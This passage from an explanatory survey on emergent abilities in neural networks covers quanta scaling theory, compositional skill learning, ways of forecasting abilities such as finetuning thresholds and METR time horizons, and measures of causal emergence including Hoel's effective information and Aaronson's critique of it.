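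This shows that the mechanism can work, but the designers built in both the power law and the all-or-nothing tasks. The number of tasks also matters, since the total loss showed plateaus and drops when Baherwani and colleagues used 16 equally frequent parity rules.

Michaud and colleagues also tested the theory on language, a harder case, by measuring the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the trend. If the theory is right, α is also 0.083, and a model needs about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve its remaining loss.

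Michaud and colleagues call a token *monogenic*, like a trait that depends on one gene, if the loss on it fell sharply between one model size and the next. They call it *polygenic* if the loss improved at several sizes, as it did on most tokens. They had only one training run per size, so a sharp drop on a single token could be luck. The polygenic label also makes the theory hard to refute, because any smooth curve can be attributed to many quanta. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete. They add that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

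They also tried to find the quanta. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they calculated how training on each token would change the model's weights, and grouped tokens that would change them in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. If the groups are quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08, and the measured exponent was about −1.24.

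Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures agree, but an uncertainty that large makes this a weak test. The scaling law depends on α, the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1, and an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44. To halve its remaining loss, a model needs about five times as many quanta if α is 0.44, and more than 30 million times as many if α is 0.04.

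### Prerequisites and rival explanations

The original theory treats quanta as independent, so the order in which a model learns them depends only on their frequency. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add prerequisites. A network that has learned to square a number can compute x⁸ by squaring three times, which may be much easier than learning x⁸ from scratch. In their version, the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by its frequency.

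With 64 parity tasks, the drop in the total loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop in the loss on a typical single task. Networks tended to learn frequent tasks first. Some experiments used pairs of tasks in which one, the parent, was part of the other, the child. When the two were about equally common, networks learned the parent first. When the child was five times as common, most networks learned the child first, apparently without using the parent. The order therefore depends on how common each task is in the training data as well as on how the tasks fit together.

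Minniti and colleagues also trained a transformer to write numbers in words and extracted 13 candidate quanta from its checkpoints. A smaller model built from these quanta matched the transformer's top prediction 84.7% of the time. The team has not yet tried the method on natural language, where skills may not have such clear boundaries.

Other researchers have applied the theory. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why an architecture that can express more kinds of computation might improve faster with scale. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a joint scaling law for model size and the amount of unrepeated text, on the reasoning that training on the same text again supplies no new rare skills.

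But several other theories also predict power laws. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same two exponents in one limiting case, but with quanta that networks learn gradually and in parallel. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) separate how much a feature helps prediction from how often it occurs. If its usefulness falls with rank as k^−β and its frequency as k^−ζ, the exponent for data is (β − 1)/ζ. This reduces to Michaud and colleagues' result when β and ζ are both α + 1.

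Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* does not rely on discrete skills to explain why larger models have lower loss. Language models represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Wider models have more room, and the part of the loss caused by interference falls in inverse proportion to the width. Another part falls as layers are added, because the layers average out one another's errors.

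All of these theories predict a power law in the total loss, so observing one doesn't show which theory is right. Researchers also usually choose a power law before fitting, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes, so a good fit is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Even if the quanta theory is right, the power law in the frequencies still needs an explanation. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) traces scaling laws to Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. It leaves open why the information in language grows as a power law.

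### How far the loss resembles a gas law

The lack of an agreed explanation has not stopped researchers from finding more precise laws for the loss. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, extend the usual formula from the end of training to the whole curve. They keep the ratio of training tokens to weights fixed and adjust the learning rate to the length of the run in a prescribed way. After a short initial stretch, the loss of every run then follows

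L(x) = L₀ + Φ(x)(L_end − L₀),

where x is the fraction of training completed, L_end is the final loss that an ordinary scaling law predicts, and L₀ is a fitted constant. The curve Φ has the same shape for small and large models, though the shape depends on how the learning rate changes during the run. Using runs with 1.18 to 4.16 billion weights, Bu and colleagues predicted the whole loss curve of a model with 7 billion weights to within 0.5%.

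The formula has no terms for skills, neurons or circuits, just as the gas laws have no terms for individual molecules. If the quanta theory is right, the regularity arises for a similar reason, because each event contributes very little to the total.

The comparison fails because a model's loss leaves out details that may still matter. Once we know the pressure of a gas, we don't need the positions of its molecules to predict its large-scale behavior, but someone who knows a model's loss may still want to know whether the model can add. They can't tell from the formula or the loss without separate tests that link loss to scores, like those of Du and colleagues.

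### Multiplying small gains

Suppose a task requires ten sub-skills. If a model succeeds at each with probability 0.8, and the failures are independent, it completes the task with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If the probability for each sub-skill rises to 0.95, the model completes the task with probability of about 0.60, so a modest gain on every sub-skill makes success more than five times as likely. This calculation depends on independence. If the sub-skills always failed together, a model with the original 0.8 success rate on each would complete the task with probability 0.8 instead of 0.11.

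The arithmetic is the same as for exact-match scoring of a long answer, with sub-skills in place of tokens. For a long sum, counting correct digits can reveal progress that exact-match scoring hides. But if a program has to fetch an encrypted file, decrypt it and total the figures inside, a failed decryption leaves the user with nothing of value, however good the other parts are. Tests of the separate parts would show progress, but no fair way of scoring the final output would, because the jump comes from the task itself rather than the scoring.

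Partial credit can also mislead when it ignores how a task works. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so they get the same partial credit, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21.

An experiment by Minniti and colleagues shows how the choice of measure affects the way progress appears, even on a task with two parts. The network had to find two parities, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and answer 0 only if both were 1. A network that has learned neither parity does best by always answering 1, which is right 75% of the time. Learning one parity settles the answer when that parity is 0, but otherwise the network still has to guess, so its best accuracy remains 75%. Its loss, however, can fall from about 0.81 bits to 0.5. In the experiment, the loss paused near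 0.5 bits and then collapsed when the network learned the other parity, whereas accuracy alone would have shown a single jump.

### Blue triangles

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) looked for the multiplying effect in diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The training set contained large red circles and three other kinds of picture, each differing from the large red circles in one property. The hardest test was to generate a small blue triangle, which differs from every kind of training picture in at least two properties.

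The models first learned the combinations in the training set, then those that differed from them in one property. After about 40 passes through the data, they suddenly produced small blue triangles. Okawa and colleagues used separate classifiers to check the shape, colour and size of each picture. The average of the three scores rose fairly smoothly, while their product stayed low and then rose sharply.

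The separate scores complicate this explanation, because colour lagged far behind shape and size. Until late in training, the model tended to draw the triangle in red. Once shape and size are nearly always right, the product of the three scores roughly equals the colour score, so the late jump was mostly a late improvement in colour. Multiplication explains why the earlier progress on shape and size did not show in the product, but not why colour improved when it did. Later steering experiments by Park and colleagues suggest that models of this kind can draw in the right colour some time before they do so on request.

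Okawa and colleagues also offer a simple formula. Suppose a model has a probability p of learning each of n basic skills at every training step, independently, and never forgets one. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)ⁿ.

If p is 0.01, the chance of having learned a single skill reaches 50% after about 69 steps. The chance of having learned all of ten skills reaches 50% after about 269 steps, and all of a hundred after about 495. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills, so in this model very complicated tasks become possible soon after moderately complicated ones.

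Under the formula, the probability for combined skills seems to rise more suddenly than it does because it stays nearly flat at first. For one skill, the probability takes 219 steps to rise from 10% to 90%, from step 10 to step 229. The same rise takes 297 steps for ten skills, from step 157 to step 454.

In a test with photographs of celebrities, where the properties were gender, hair colour and smiling, the model only partly followed the same order of learning. It learned one new combination before some of the combinations it had trained on.

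### When separate facts connect

Multiplication requires a known list of parts. Lubana and colleagues studied a different kind of combination, in which a model suddenly connects separate facts. They trained a transformer on an artificial language with an English-like grammar, 900 things and 18,000 properties. These were divided into ten classes, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. The model also had to unscramble sentences and write new ones from given words.

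The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and its scores on unscrambling and sentence building rose soon afterwards. The losses on these tasks also dropped, so strict scoring does not explain the jumps. Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent only if several tasks improve together when the model learns some structure in the data that all those tasks require.

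After about 10,000 steps, the model started to get better at a third kind of rule, about which descriptions suit which things. It eventually got 30–35% of these pairings right. Memorising the pairs it had seen could have taken it to 20% at most, so it must have inferred the others it got right.

Percolation theory, which physicists use to study networks of random links, offers one account of how small skills combine. In this account, each thing and each property in a class is a dot, and two dots are linked when a training sentence puts them together. If "man" and "lawyer" are both linked to "tall", and "man" is also linked to "walks", a path runs from "lawyer" to "walks". The model could then infer that lawyers walk without having read it. When there are few links, the dots form many small clusters, and most such paths don't exist. Once the number of links passes a critical value, one cluster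 contains a sizeable share of all the dots. For E things and K properties, that value is about √(EK). In a class of 90 things and 1,800 properties, it is about 400 links, or a quarter of one per cent of the possible pairs.

The large cluster grows steadily from nothing once the links pass this number, so the theory predicts a bend in the curve instead of a leap. It also predicts that with four times as many properties, the bend should come after twice as much training. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, and the point at which the model began to generalise about descriptions moved as predicted. This is unusually good evidence for a theory of emergent abilities because the prediction was quantitative. However, the theory predicts only how the bend moves, not the training step at which it occurs.

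The theory's prediction failed for unscrambling sentences that contain descriptions. On this task, the training needed to reach the bend grew as the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so four times as many properties required eight times as much training. When the researchers doubled the number of things, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They cannot explain this, but suspect that the model also has to learn a separate unscrambling mechanism. The theory predicts when the model learns the structure, but not when it can use that structure for a particular task.

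### The order of skills in language models

If large skills depend on smaller ones, models should learn them in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, call this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. They tested it on models from several families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, using 91 simple tasks, 38 of which combined others. For example, a model might have to turn "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison.

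Early on, the models learned to copy and to answer simple questions about what a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change between upper and lower case, then to produce word forms such as plurals, and later to translate. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation between the orders in which they learned these skills was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. The correlations ranged from 0.64, between the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo-2 model, to 0.93. The orders were similar even between models trained on quite different text.

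Some of this agreement depends on how Liu and colleagues defined learning. When they used the point at which a model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50. They fairly object that a weak model can reach 80% of a low best score without being able to do the task. But the fixed threshold is also biased. They ranked all the tasks a model never learned joint last, so two models could agree partly because both failed at the same hard tasks.

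In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. Those three all involved giving the first letter of something. They may have more to do with the tests than with the models, since the test of the first-letter skill alone included whole sentences, while the composites used single words.

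The study can be reconciled with the experiments in which Pythia models with different seeds learned the same skill at very different times. The 91 tasks range from copying a string to solving reasoning problems, so models can still learn the easy tasks before the hard ones even if the timing of each task shifts a lot at random. Liu and colleagues also averaged over many examples of most tasks and used only about 20 checkpoints per model, so they would have missed most differences in timing between skills that models learn close together.

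In their last experiment, they tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task changed during training without testing the checkpoints on that task. They recorded a model's average internal activity while it did each task correctly, and assumed that tasks with similar activity have similar learning curves. For 26 composite tasks, the predicted curves accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation in the real ones, depending on the model. Predictions based only on the simple tasks had larger errors for every model, by 13.5 percentage points of accuracy on average, so knowing how a model learns the parts was not enough to reconstruct how it learns to combine them.

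The method also needs a model that can already do the composite task, because it uses activity recorded during correct answers. After a model has acquired a skill, developers can use the method to reconstruct how that skill developed, but they can't use it to predict that a skill will appear.

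## How far new abilities can be predicted

Under the 2022 definition, an ability is emergent only if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. If small models already do a task fairly well, a forecaster may misjudge how well a larger one will do it. If small models all score at chance, the forecaster may misjudge the size, or the pretraining loss, at which scores will start to rise. Nobody can make either forecast for a task that no one has thought of yet.

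### Extending a curve that already rises

In the best-known successful forecast, OpenAI predicted the score of GPT-4 (2023) on a set of programming problems from models trained with about a thousandth of the computing power. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that such forecasts are for tasks where smaller models already do better than chance, so there is a curve to extend. There was no such curve for three-digit addition in the six smallest versions of GPT-3, because they all scored close to zero.

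Even a curve that rises can be hard to extend. A common method is to fit a formula such as

score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

to small models, where the loss comes from a chosen sample of text and a, b and c are constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved in this smooth and predictable way. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

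Some of that irregularity comes from how researchers set up their tests. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. The two teams used different numbers of answer options, among other things. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one set of models because those models all had similar losses, but a trend appeared across a wider range of losses. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how often forecasting is possible in principle, though it is good evidence that a developer can't assume a formula will work on a new task.

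How loss relates to ability also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4. At the same loss on ordinary web pages, the RedPajama models were better at answering questions in a conversation. At the same loss on computer code, the C4 models did better.

### Wrong answers also move

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) investigates it by following the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right option. Taking the exponential gives the probability itself, and dividing this by the total probability of all the listed options gives the right option's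 share. The model gets a point if that share is the largest.

The first two quantities depend only on the right option, but the share and the point also depend on the wrong options. Suppose a larger model gives both the right option and one wrong option more probability than a smaller model does, while the probabilities of the other options stay negligible.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
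| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the right option | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Right option's share | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model has become twice as likely to produce the right answer, just as a scaling law might have predicted, and it loses the point. (The probabilities are low because a model spreads them over everything that could come next, including text that isn't on the list.)

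Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters with five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' results and the computing power used to train them. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the result was the logarithm of the right option's probability. When the result was the right option's share of the total probability given to the listed options, the figure was only 40%. Switching from the share to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

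The last drop is partly a result of using correlations. Suppose a family of models gets a question wrong up to some size and right at every larger size, which is the most orderly pattern accuracy can follow. If the models are evenly spaced and the switch comes after a fraction t of them, the rank correlation is about √(3t(1 − t)). This exceeds 0.75 only if the switch comes in the middle half of the range. A question that every model gets right has no correlation with computing power, though its score is easy to predict. But this objection doesn't apply to the biggest drop, from 90% to 40%, which happens at an earlier step, where results are still continuous.

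Changes in the probabilities of wrong options don't necessarily cancel out over a large test. If the right option has a probability of 0.4, the model gets the point when three wrong options have 0.2 each, but loses it when one of them has the full 0.6. Predicting the average score therefore requires knowing how probability is divided on individual questions, not just the average share of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question. They found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together, which offers some hope for this approach. However, for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they did not try to make such a forecast.

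This explains why scores on multiple-choice tests are noisy and sometimes fall. It explains less well why MMLU scores stay flat and later rise, because independent movements on thousands of questions would be unlikely to start favouring the right answers at the same loss.

### Finding the threshold in advance

When every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no upward trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues produce one by *finetuning* models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Finetuned models start to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that only see a few examples in their prompt, so the ability appears in weaker models. More finetuning data moves this threshold to a still higher loss. The researchers measure how the threshold changes as they use less data and extrapolate to predict where it would be without finetuning.

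They describe the score with a flat line that bends upwards:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

Here L is the pretraining loss, B is the score before the ability appears, E is the loss at which it appears and A is the steepness of the rise afterwards. The threshold E depends on D, the number of finetuning examples:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants that the researchers fit to the finetuned models. To predict what happens without finetuning, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

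They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. They made forecasts using only checkpoints of the smallest model, which scored at or near chance, and checked them against the two larger models. The tasks were MMLU, the maths problems in GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. On all four, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one.

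Snell and colleagues then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, it still worked when the first model to beat chance took 4.3 times as much computing power to train as the best model used for the forecast. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed even though another based on less training had succeeded, so the exact factors depend partly on luck.

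An error of 0.1 in the loss also makes a large difference to the predicted model size. In a further experiment, the researchers used Meta's LLaMA 2 models to forecast performance on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Even the version with 70 billion weights solved only 0.16% of them. The method put the threshold about 0.15 below that model's loss. By the LLaMA 2 scaling law, reaching it would take about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 would change the predicted size by a factor of almost three. Most of the forecasts on the four tested tasks had errors smaller than the limit. Nobody could check the APPS forecast, since Meta never trained a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

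This method improves on extending a flat line, but it can only predict the abilities of models trained with up to four times as much computing power. It could not have predicted the abilities of the largest GPT-3 model from the next largest, because the largest had more than 13 times as many weights. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but that was an easier kind of forecast.

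Nobody knows why finetuning moves the threshold. It may bring out an ability that the small model already has, as steering did with the image models that could draw small blue circles. It may also speed up learning that would otherwise happen later in pretraining. Which explanation is right affects how far one can trust the method. Snell and colleagues warn that finetuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent. A small model that lacks several of those skills may learn little from a few hundred examples.

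### Forecasting from very small models

Forecasting from tiny models would take much less compute, but scaling laws fitted to models with fewer than 100 million weights have a reputation for being unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the main cause is poor tuning of *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. Small models are unusually sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings brought a model with 4 million weights close to its best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million.

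If a researcher tries four random settings at the smallest size, there is a 72% chance that none of them comes close. With 64 settings, the chance falls to about 0.5%. This fits what the team found when it used models with 4 to 34 million weights to predict the losses of larger ones. With four settings per size, the team saw no scaling law. With 64, the law appeared but gave imprecise forecasts, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million weights. The search is practical because one training run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

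A forecast can be accurate at eight times the size of the largest fitted model and still be wrong for much larger models. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with independent sets of runs, the curves agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger sizes. At those sizes, a forecast depends mostly on the loss that remains however large the model gets, and small models provide very little information about that loss.

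These are forecasts of loss, which was already the most predictable quantity. To connect loss to abilities, Lourie and colleagues rely on the link between loss and scores that Du and colleagues and others found in models trained on the same data. This link also holds across different designs. So if a new design needs less compute to reach every loss, its developer can expect it to need less compute to reach every ability, even without knowing what those abilities are. This probably holds better for averages over many questions than for single skills, since runs with similar losses sometimes differ in whether they have learned a particular skill. The link fails when the training data changes, as it usually does between one commercial model and the next.

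As of 2026, forecasters can predict the loss well over moderate distances, and they can often predict scores that have already begun to rise. The methods described here work over much shorter distances when scores are still at chance.

### A smooth trend across many tasks

Another approach is to combine many tasks into one measure and follow it from model to model. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the simplest version of the calculation, a model's chance p of completing a task that takes a person t minutes follows

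log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where β is the same for all models and α measures the ability of this one. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. Each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount, β, to a model's measured ability.

METR (2026) reported in January that the longest horizon on its original set of tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Horizons grow about threefold a year at the older rate and about tenfold at the newer one.

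The speed of the trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a forum writer using the name ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time is unchanged.

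Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

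Forecasts based on the trend have a mixed record. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a new model's horizon at around 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's March estimate was weak evidence that the forecast had failed, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. The January forecast now looks rather good, although the change of tasks makes the comparison loose.

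The rate of improvement can also change. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies progress in AI, found that a separate, steeper line for reasoning models fit the data best on three of four measures. On those three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Forecasts extrapolated only from the earlier models would have been too low on the three measures, even if the earlier trend had been smooth.

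### Why the trend does not identify the next ability

A model's time horizon can help predict how many tasks it will complete without showing which ones, much as a life insurer can forecast how many customers will die next year without knowing who they will be. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed on half of the tasks that take people about that long, but its chance of success varied from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had varying results only on the rest.

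Suppose a test contains 30 tasks that each take a person two hours, and a model can do ten of them. A forecaster correctly predicts that its successor will do those ten and five more. There are 15,504 ways to choose five tasks from the remaining 20, all giving the same total. Knowing more about the tasks would narrow the choice, since models tend to learn simple skills before the harder ones that use them. A forecaster needs such information to predict a single ability, but the trend leaves it out, because the time horizon is a coarse-graining that discards the differences between tasks of the same length.

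The trend is also a poor guide to tasks unlike those in the test. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result, and METR found that models do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The companies' figures come from different kinds of work, so the gap shows that a horizon on one collection of tasks may reveal little about another, not that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

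### Knowing what to test

All these methods require someone to choose a task first. Snell and colleagues need hundreds of solved examples for finetuning, and METR needs people who can do the task and a way to score the result. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it needed harder tasks for the next models. Researchers can prepare tests for dangers they have named, such as help with biological weapons, but they cannot use these methods to predict an ability that nobody has thought of.

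Predicting a model's loss is not enough to predict its abilities. With fixed training data, the loss may largely determine what the model can do, but a forecaster still needs to know which abilities go with that loss. Similarly, an alloy's composition determines its melting point, but a metallurgist may have to melt a sample to find it. A forecaster can't test a model before it is trained, and even afterward has to think of the right test.

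Better forecasting methods are unlikely to prevent all surprises. Developers can use them to tell when models are about to master a known task, but an unexpected use of a model or combination of its skills may become apparent only when somebody tries it.

### Does a predicted ability stop being emergent?

If emergent abilities must be unpredictable, whether an ability counts as emergent can depend on the prediction method, as MMLU shows. The smallest OpenLLaMA model has flat scores, and extrapolating from them leads us to predict that larger versions will also fail. If we finetune the same checkpoints, we can predict roughly where the scores will rise. The ability is still emergent under a strict reading of the 2022 definition, because the original scores alone don't predict it and finetuning supplied new information. Under a looser reading, it stopped being emergent in 2024, when Snell and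 colleagues published their finetuning method, although the models had not changed.

On either reading, how unpredictable an ability is depends on the forecaster's data and methods as well as on the model. This is a good reason to leave unpredictability out of an account of what emergence is, as Carroll and Parola do.

Bedau's "only by simulation" criterion avoids this problem, and the results so far are little evidence against it. To predict the threshold for MMLU, Snell and colleagues needed many finetuning runs and a model that had already received almost a quarter of the training needed to reach it. They predicted only the approximate loss at which the average score starts to rise, not which questions the larger model would answer correctly. A method that predicted much further ahead, or that worked without training any models, would be stronger evidence of a shortcut around simulation.

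Developers need to know how far ahead a particular forecast works and how large its errors are. The terms "emergent" and "predictable" are too vague to convey this.

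## Tests for genuine emergence in neural networks

If emergence doesn't depend on what a forecaster knows, it has to depend on how the system is organised. Complexity scientists, who study systems with many interacting parts, look for a small set of macro variables that predict what a system will do, such that knowing its finer details adds nothing to the prediction. Engineers build bridges without using quantum mechanics. Economists forecast recessions, less reliably, from interest rates and unemployment without following every household. Neither case involves an abrupt change. Krakauer and colleagues apply the same requirement to language models. They count success at a task as evidence of emergence only if the network has also formed new coarse-grained variables that account for the success.

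Researchers have developed several numerical tests of this idea. Most of them work well on systems far smaller than a language model.

### Effective information

In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued that a system's macro description can capture more about cause and effect than its micro description. They measured this with *effective information*, the number of bits that the system's current state provides about its next state when an experimenter sets the current state at random, with every state equally likely.

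Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives an example with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to one of those same three states, each with probability 1/3. From state 4 it always stays in state 4. If all four starting states are equally likely, so are all four next states, which is an uncertainty of 2 bits. A starting state of 4 removes all of that uncertainty. Any other starting state leaves three equally likely outcomes, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and this happens three quarters of the time. The effective information is therefore

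2 − ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 0.81 bits.

If we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call state 4 B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. The current state now determines the next one, which gives 1 bit of information when A and B are equally likely. Hoel and colleagues call the gain of 0.19 bits over the four-state description *causal emergence*. Merging halves the maximum information the system could carry, from 2 bits to 1, but raises the share it actually carries from 41% to 100%.

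Effective information can rise under grouping even when a system has no randomness. Hoel describes six deterministic logic gates whose effective information rises from 2.43 to 3 bits under the best grouping, because many different ungrouped states lead to the same next state. Hoel compares a macro description to an error-correcting code. Using the four states as four symbols would send 2 bits at a time with many errors, while using A and B would send 1 bit at a time with none.

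### Where the extra information comes from

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the gain a "normalization issue". The comparison uses different starting probabilities at the two levels. When the four states are equally likely, A has a probability of 3/4. When A and B are equally likely instead, state 4 has a probability of 1/2 and each of the other states has a probability of only 1/6. Using the same starting probabilities at both levels removes the gain.

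| Starting probabilities | Information from the four states | Information from A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four states 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A and B 1/2 each | 1 bit | 1 bit |

This has to happen in general, because the micro state determines the macro state. When the two descriptions use matching probabilities, the micro description can never do worse than the macro one.

Hoel's paper anticipates part of this objection by arguing that nature also acts on systems with its own statistical regularities, some of which may suit a macro description. But if nature supplies the probabilities, the measure should use those instead of assuming that all macro states are equally likely. Hoel later replied to Aaronson directly in *a primer on causal emergence*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, calling Aaronson's criticism a misunderstanding. The survey *Emergence and Causality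 in Complex Systems* defends equal probabilities because they make the result depend only on the system's mechanism, not on the data it has received. That is an advantage when comparing two mechanisms, but "equal" still means something different at each level of the same mechanism. *Consilience in Causation* reports causal emergence on more than a dozen other measures of causation, so the effect is probably not a quirk of one formula, though Aaronson's objection was to the comparison between levels.

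Maximising effective information can also merge states that behave differently. *Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique of Hoel's theory, gives a three-state example in which state 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.2 and state 2 does so with probability 0.1. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, so the rule selects the merged description. In that description, the probability is 0.15, which is wrong for both states. The critique compares this to total cholesterol, which combines two substances. If they affect the heart differently, changing the total has no definite effect.

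In another example from the critique, the rule merges two states when applied one step ahead but none when applied two steps ahead. The merged description still forecasts two steps correctly, so the preferred level depends on the time step, not on whether the description works. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), a revision of the theory, addresses the problem of unlike states by checking every macro description against the micro dynamics and discarding any that are inconsistent with them.

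The calculation is hard to apply to large systems because it needs the probability of moving from any state to any other, and 300 neurons that are each on or off already have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ joint states. There are also too many possible groupings of states to search them all. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and ten states in 115,975. According to *Quantifying emergent complexity*, most groupings are poor causal descriptions, like a random grouping of a computer's logic gates.

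### Comparing the whole with its parts

A measure that Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed in 2020 doesn't require a list of states. It needs only recordings of the parts and a proposed macro variable V:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(part *i* now; V next).

Here I is *mutual information*, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another, and the sum runs over all the parts. Suppose two bits keep changing at random, but they either always match or always differ. If V records whether they match, its current value predicts its future value perfectly, which contributes 1 bit. Neither bit alone gives any information about V, so Ψ is 1. A positive Ψ establishes emergence in this sense, but a negative Ψ doesn't rule it out.

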